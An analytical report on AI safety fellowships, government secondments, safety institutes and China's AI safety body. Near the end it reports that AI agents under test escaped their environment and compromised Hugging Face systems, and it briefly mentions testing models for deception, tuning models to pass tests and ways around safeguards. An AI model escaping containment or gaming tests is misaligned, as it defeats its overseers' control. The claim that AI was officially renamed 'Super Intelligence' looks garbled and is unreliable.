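A graduate's new job adds to the field only if the employer could not have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. If junior researchers are plentiful, a fellowship may mainly affect which of them gets the job. It could still save employers the trouble of screening applicants.

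For anyone who hopes to change institutions abroad, where graduates work matters as much as whether they work in AI safety. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows of a British programme and their employers. Nearly all the employers are American or British, such as RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. The clearest exception is Mila, a research institute in Montreal. ERA chose these 27 from more than 200 and does not say where they came from, so the list shows what kind of career the programme presents as a success, but not how many fellows emigrated.

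Much AI safety research remains concentrated in a few institutions in the United States and Europe, according to Policy Innovation Lab, a research group at Stellenbosch University in South Africa. An Indian engineer who wants a full-time job in the field may find few openings at home, and so have reason to move to one of these hubs. Most foreigners who earned graduate degrees in computer science and engineering in the United States in the 1990s stayed in the country.

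Many participants join in order to leave their employer, so they lack the kind of home institution that a reactor operator has. ARENA describes much of its June 2026 group as academics hoping to leave academia. When a postdoctoral researcher leaves her university for a safety organisation in London, ARENA has met its goal, but her old department has lost the person most likely to raise AI safety there.

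AI safety as a whole may benefit on balance when trained engineers move abroad. A few companies build the most capable systems, so a cautious engineer may prevent more harm by joining one of them than by staying where nobody trains such models. But these departures are much less attractive to a government that wants its own universities and regulators to understand the risks.

### New groups and a shared outlook

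The best evidence that these programs led to AI safety activity in participants' home countries comes from the South African camp. Four participants founded the first AI safety group at Witwatersrand, and two founded the first at Stellenbosch. These groups can reach students who will never take a course abroad, and they give their founders local peers, whom someone returning alone would lack. The report does not give the groups' sizes or how long they lasted.

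The Cape Town fellowship tries to build something more permanent. Its organisers wanted to offer a cheaper alternative to the British and American hubs, supply researchers to three South African universities and help people who struggle to get visas elsewhere. But holding a programme outside the established hubs may not stop people leaving. The people its director had already helped move into AI safety include a MATS fellow and a software engineer at BlueDot.

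Part-time courses may disrupt people's lives less. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports on TARA, which covers ARENA's material in Saturday sessions. On average, its 19 respondents put their chance of finishing that material alone at 42%. These are only guesses, but a weekly class plausibly helps people finish. Someone who studies on Saturdays can also try out an idea with colleagues on Monday.

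MATS defends its record mainly on speed and a few very large successes. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. He quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If Hobbhahn is right, that one outcome could outweigh many ordinary placements. His claim is a founder's opinion of his own past, but founders usually know how they met their colleagues and first funders.

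Critics worry about the beliefs that the programmes spread along with skills. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that AI safety has become an epistemic community whose research and recruitment reinforce each other. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which stresses the interests of future generations. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their view, the community fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and its members carry both into companies, universities and governments. They contrast this community with "AI ethics" researchers, who emphasise harms that AI already causes.

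Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world avoided academia's problems but may have given up some of its strengths.

This criticism applies well to MATS's reference ordering of risks, which favours applicants who already agree about what matters most. The Cape Town fellowship shows the same tension. Its organisers hoped to shape an African research agenda, but the Cooperative AI Foundation set the main topics, and most of the named mentors work in North America or Europe.

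Still, every safety profession wants recruits who share its priorities, and Pugwash needed some agreement among its members to work. A shared outlook becomes a problem when members stop noticing evidence against it, or when colleagues reject a sound safety practice because they associate it with a movement they dislike. The foreign-educated leaders that Dreher and Yu studied faced similar suspicion. An engineer can probably win over a sceptical team more easily by showing them a failed test than by arguing about future generations.

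### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposes a test that would cost little. Popular programmes turn away many people who were nearly good enough, and already hold their scores and contact details. An evaluator could use these as follows:

1. Rank past applicants by the score they received before the decision.
2. Take those just above the admission line and those just below it.
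3. Publish in advance what will count as success, such as full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision.
4. Have someone who does not know which applicants got in find out what became of them.
5. Compare the two groups.

This is a simple version of a regression discontinuity design. The full version uses everyone's scores to estimate how outcomes rise with the score, then tests for a jump at the cutoff.

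The comparison is fair only if applicants just above the admission cutoff are much like those just below it. MATS's own data suggest that they are. Information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. The coding test predicted who got in but not how well fellows did. Few people could confidently say that the last applicant to get an offer was better than the first on the waiting list, which held about 63 names in summer 2026. Since MATS mentors rank their own applicants, the evaluator would need to compare people who applied to the same mentor.

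The harder problem is numbers. Suppose that half of the near-misses end up in AI safety, and the programme raises this to 60%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These two thresholds give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

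The evaluator would therefore need about 385 people on each side of the cutoff, or 770 in all, and the full regression discontinuity design would need more. If each MATS cohort contributed 20 people from each side, reaching 385 would take 20 cohorts, or nearly seven years at the present rate of three a year. Taking 60 from each side would require only seven cohorts, but 60 is half of a cohort's fellows, and the strongest of them would no longer resemble the people who just missed out. A single cohort with 60 on each side could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 74%.

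Some people who receive offers never attend, which again raises the number of people the test needs. In ARENA's latest round, eight of the 35 people selected could not come. The evaluator should still count them in the upper group, because people who are free to attend may differ from those who are not. But if only 77% attend, a ten-point effect on participants shrinks to under eight points for the whole group, and the test needs about 650 people on each side.

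Programmes could reach these numbers by pooling their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends, but they would learn only whether such programmes work on average, not which ones work. Rejected applicants also often go elsewhere. Someone whom MATS turns down may join ERA instead, so the test would compare MATS with the alternatives rather than with no programme at all.

Another objection came from an ML4Good organiser, who said the three best participants in a camp often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The test would not compare those three with similar people. When another commenter asked about programmes whose impact comes mostly from a few people, Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody in the discussion offered data on this. The test would help a funder decide whether to expand a programme, but not whether the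 programme should exist.

Safety norms would be harder to study than careers, which can be traced on LinkedIn. The evaluator could give both groups the same simulated release decision, with a deadline and an unexplained test result, and record who asks for a delay. Participants would know they were being watched, so it would be better to ask their colleagues about their conduct too, if employers allowed it. Both methods need people to cooperate. At the 46% response rate of MATS's 2024 survey, the evaluator would have to approach about 840 people in each group to hear from 385, and those who replied might not be typical. Programmes that place people inside AI companies or government institutes are better placed to observe daily conduct.

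A lottery among qualified applicants would be even more convincing. The World Bank's *Decoding Bootcamps* describes a randomised trial of a coding course in Medellín, Colombia. Kidd opposes a lottery at MATS. He argues that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, that results would take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that there may be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities. These are serious objections to randomising places, but they do not apply to studying past applicants, which would not affect admissions. ML4Good says it aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

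## Secondments and expert exchanges in AI

On a secondment, an engineer works temporarily at another organisation and then returns to her own, whereas many people join AI safety fellowships in order to leave their employer. Secondments are therefore the closest counterpart in AI to the year that Chinese reactor operators spent in France. Governments have announced several secondment schemes since 2024, but figures on who has taken part are hard to find.

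### Staff postings

Most of the announcements concern AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The following April they said their institutes would explore "personnel exchanges", according to the US Department of Commerce. In May 2024 Britain and Canada agreed on "a new secondments initiative" (UK government, *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, 2024). A May 2026 pact between Britain and Australia also promises to "open the door to staff exchanges" (UK government, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, 2026).

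The last two announcements do not say how many people would go or for how long. Anyone who went would return to a government institute, which tests models but does not decide when a company releases them.

Japan has a scheme that lends company staff to the government. Japan AISI's *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), a recruitment guide from the country's institute, explains how it works:

- The employer signs a contract with the public agency that houses the institute. The agency pays the secondee's salary to the employer.
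- Secondees normally work full time but spend one day a month back at their employer, where they report on their work and ask what the company needs. Specialists can instead come for two or three days a week.
- They can pass on what they learn as long as this does not breach confidentiality.
- Their employer cannot bid for projects they work on.

According to the guide, one option after the secondment is to return to the employer as a specialist in AI governance, security or evaluation. The monthly visits should make that return easier, because colleagues will already have heard about the new methods. The visits also remind the secondee that she will later work for her employer again, which may make her less willing to criticise its products.

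The Japanese institute had 35 staff in December 2025, 20 of them full time, but the guide does not give the number of secondees or the length of their stays. Its director still holds an executive post at an insurance company, according to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). A ruling-party proposal published by Japan's Cabinet Office would increase the staff from 30 to 60 and have every ministry send someone. The scheme is domestic, so secondees would learn foreign standards mainly through the institute's work with its counterparts abroad.

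Britain has relied more on hiring. Its institute, UK AISI, lists leaders who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and more than 100 technical staff with experience in industry, universities and non-profits. They appear to be permanent recruits, so the institute gains their knowledge of how companies work, but the companies don't get staff back from the institute.

The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered guest researcher arrangements as well as jobs. By September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* stated that employment required US citizenship, and none of the centre's six teams was hiring. (The extra "S" stands for "Super". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump has officially renamed AI "Super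 Intelligence".) NIST does not say whether the citizenship rule also covers guest researchers.

### Testing models together

Ten members now belong to an international network of institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network has run at least three joint exercises:

1. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of one model, described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).
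2. Singapore, Japan and Britain then led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
3. In July 2025 members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the participants.

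The lists of participants in the second and third exercises name every member except the United States.

This joint work resembles the Twinning projects in Morocco. Its clearest result so far is a guidance document that the network completed around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to define a test's purpose, keep results comparable, find out the most a model can do, and keep proper logs.

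The document shows that the institutes agree on good practice, but not that their staff follow it. An evaluator could check by giving several institutes the same model and seeing whether their results are closer together than before. The guidance is also written for outside testers and doesn't cover what a company should do when a test gives a worrying result the day before a release.

Government testers work with AI companies before they release models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements between the American centre and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements put testers close to release decisions, but the companies take part voluntarily.

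### Meetings between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, introduces them through the 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell that led to the Pugwash conferences. IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. At the fifth, a three-day meeting in London, participants drafted and signed a statement about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

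Some people take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) more than once. The computer scientist Andrew Yao signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and Geoffrey Hinton signed the last two, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Pugwash also benefited from such repeated contact. But the best-known IDAIS participants are academics, who return to students and advisory roles rather than to a team about to release a product.

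A signature is weak evidence that the meetings changed anyone's mind, because people who accept an invitation to discuss extreme risks from AI are probably already worried about them.

The scientists kept meeting while official contact lapsed. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the US and Chinese governments last held an AI dialogue in May 2024. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one in May 2026.

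### The people behind China's institute

China launched its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a summit in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. The paper describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and research groups under the industry ministry.

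In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year. It did not test models, although several of its members did. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Four people with strong foreign ties helped to build it:

| Person | Position in China | Foreign ties |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Leads a computer science institute and an AI college at Tsinghua | A main convener of IDAIS |
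| Xue Lan | Heads Tsinghua's AI governance institute and advises the State Council, China's cabinet | Signed two of the first three IDAIS statements; dean of a master's programme with about 80% foreign students |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister; leads a security centre at Tsinghua | Her centre holds long-running talks with US think tanks |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; sits on a national AI governance committee | Served on a UN advisory body; signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI |

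Like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, they already had access to their government. They have also kept up their contacts. Zeng launched a research network with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge in 2025, according to Beijing Normal University (2025). In April 2026, Xue spoke about existential risk at a meeting in Washington chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

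### From foreign meetings to Chinese documents

Singer and colleagues' account makes it possible to compare the dates of the exchanges with those of Chinese policies:

- **2019–2021:** Fu led work on principles that called for AI to be safe and controllable. The science ministry then published ethical norms that said AI must always stay under human control. Xue chaired the advisory body responsible.
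- **2023:** Chinese scientists signed the extinction statement and attended the first IDAIS meeting. China joined the AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes.
- **June 2024:** At a conference in Beijing, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark's comments raised the idea of a Chinese institute.
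- **July 2024:** The Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety.
- **February 2025:** CnAISDA's launch document called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.
- **April 2025:** A study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring and emergency response.

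Later that year, China's most influential AI standards body published a roadmap that showed growing concern about loss of control over AI and misuse of open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

The idea of a national institute very probably came from abroad. The launch document referred to other countries' institutes, and the functions it listed for them (evaluation, research and standard setting) largely matched those of the British one. It is much less clear that the exchanges created the underlying concern, because the 2021 norms came before both IDAIS and Bletchley. The exchanges seem to have given people who were already worried a model to copy and more standing at home, which is a real effect but different from persuading sceptics.

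China may also have built the institute mainly to gain a seat at international meetings. Singer and colleagues think this probably explains most of the government's support. The institute's website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development" while its Chinese name reverses them. This looks like what Johnston calls social influence. But the Politburo's statement and the standards roadmap were addressed largely to Chinese officials and companies, so they are harder to explain as attempts to impress foreigners. China's leaders also had a new domestic reason to worry, since a dangerous model could now come from a Chinese company.

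The evidence from companies consists mostly of promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers pledged to publish safety frameworks that would set thresholds for action. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed then, and two more signed later. A Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry then wrote its own commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Companies may find a safety rule easier to accept when it comes from a Chinese body, much as foreign-educated leaders had to avoid looking like clients of their host country. The companies may also have found it awkward to refuse a ministry-linked alliance.

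China Daily reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlighted these commitments. But signing them does not show that a company has ever delayed a release because of an unexplained test result. Singer and colleagues found that, as of June 2025, CnAISDA had not yet turned its international work into substantive domestic policy, such as rigorous tests of Chinese models. The ideas could also reach companies in other ways, such as through an undergraduate class within Yao's institute that supplies staff to many of China's leading AI start-ups.

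The views of four eminent people are also weak evidence of what ordinary researchers think. A survey could help if it recorded where each researcher had trained as well as where they worked. Comparing researchers in China with those in the United States would mix the effect of training with the effects of employers, news coverage and caution in answering politically sensitive questions. Comparing researchers who trained abroad with colleagues at the same Chinese company who trained in China would be more informative, though those who went abroad may have differed before they left.

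### What a visitor to a leading company would see

A visiting engineer might start with the company's safety framework, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

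Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry if one company relaxed its own. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clear justification.

These scores measure what companies have written, and a careful company may do more than it promises. One of the assessors, Siméon Campos, also led the work behind the criteria, so other experts might weight the criteria differently. Still, EDF could cite a procedure under which it would have shut down the Taishan reactor, while an engineer who took home a typical, vague AI framework could not tell her colleagues when to stop a release or who had the authority to do so.

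California can now fine large AI developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but it may also encourage them to write vague ones.

The visitor would have to learn the rest by watching, and what she saw might not be reassuring. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms that could have the same effect at AI companies:

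- **Production pressure:** People who want a delay have to prove that the model is dangerous, when others should have to show that it is safe.
- **False assurance:** Staff treat the last release, which did no obvious harm, as evidence that the next one is safe.
- **Structural secrecy:** A safety team's findings don't reach the people who decide, simply because they work in different parts of the company.
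- **Weak oversight:** The company sets, runs and enforces its own tests.

The paper argues largely by analogy with Challenger and two other disasters. It cites former safety staff who publicly said their companies put products first, but people who leave in protest may not be typical. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies show how such drift happens, not how often it ends in failure. The argument is therefore a good guide to what a visitor should look for, but weak evidence of what she would find at any particular company.

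None of the four mechanisms requires anyone to act in bad faith. A visitor could admire her hosts' sincerity and still pick up their tolerance of unexplained results. Tunisian officers seem to have picked up American habits in a similar way, without anyone setting out to teach them. Kroll and colleagues warn that she might also absorb constant rushing and a reluctance to pass on bad news. They suggest that organisations should reward "curmudgeons", people who persistently look for faults.

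A visitor would probably learn most from a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During such an incident, a visitor could see how quickly staff reported the problem, whether anyone had raised it earlier and how managers had replied. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing, which would give her written replies to check. But hosts are least likely to welcome outsiders during an incident.

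### Nationality, secrecy and export controls

Chinese engineers face the highest barriers. The United States has placed BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names, and members of Congress have proposed limits on AI research with China. American officials also fear that technical cooperation could accidentally improve China's military or other dangerous capabilities. Other countries have been more open. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations.

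Even friendly governments may find it hard to learn from the United States at present. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it. By November the American centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reports that earlier in the year the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the centre, but replaced him before he had finished joining. A secondee's usefulness depends on stable relationships, which can end when a minister or director changes.

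### Can hosts share safety methods alone?

The main argument for sharing safety methods with a rival is that its accidents could harm everyone, and the Hugging Face incident is a small example. Tsinghua CISS, Fu's security centre, cites reports that an open-source Chinese model from Zhipu helped bring the escaped agent under control. The centre proposes that China and the United States begin by addressing misuse, for instance by agreeing which critical infrastructure to protect and drawing up a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities. It considers the obstacles more political than technical.

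This argument is convincing for agreements about conduct, but less so for technical methods. Testers need to know the most a model can do, and the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability can also make it more useful to a competitor or an attacker. Even a method that only makes models more reliable would help a competitor sell them. A set of test questions about biological weapons may show what knowledge a weapon-maker lacks. The Canadian institute therefore recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their methods but withhold dangerous questions and ways around a model's safeguards.

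As with nuclear training, the added risk depends on what the visitor could not have learned elsewhere. It also varies a great deal with what the host shares:

| What the host shares | Use for safety | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delay a release, and how managers answer objections | Shows how to protect people who speak up | Reveals some business information |
| Reports of past incidents | Help others avoid the same failure | May expose weaknesses that remain unfixed |
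| Test designs and record-keeping | Make results comparable | Lets developers tune models to pass |
| Ways to bring out a model's full ability | Stop testers from underestimating it | Improve a rival's models |
| Weapons questions and ways around safeguards | Test the worst cases | Direct help to attackers |

The top row is the closest to a safety norm and the least dangerous to share. But a visitor can learn whether staff follow such rules only by being present when a release is in doubt, and she would then also see the unreleased model and the company's plans. A host could instead let her join a realistic exercise using an old model. It could also send its own staff to her employer, as European officials went to Morocco, so her colleagues could practise the same decisions with her.
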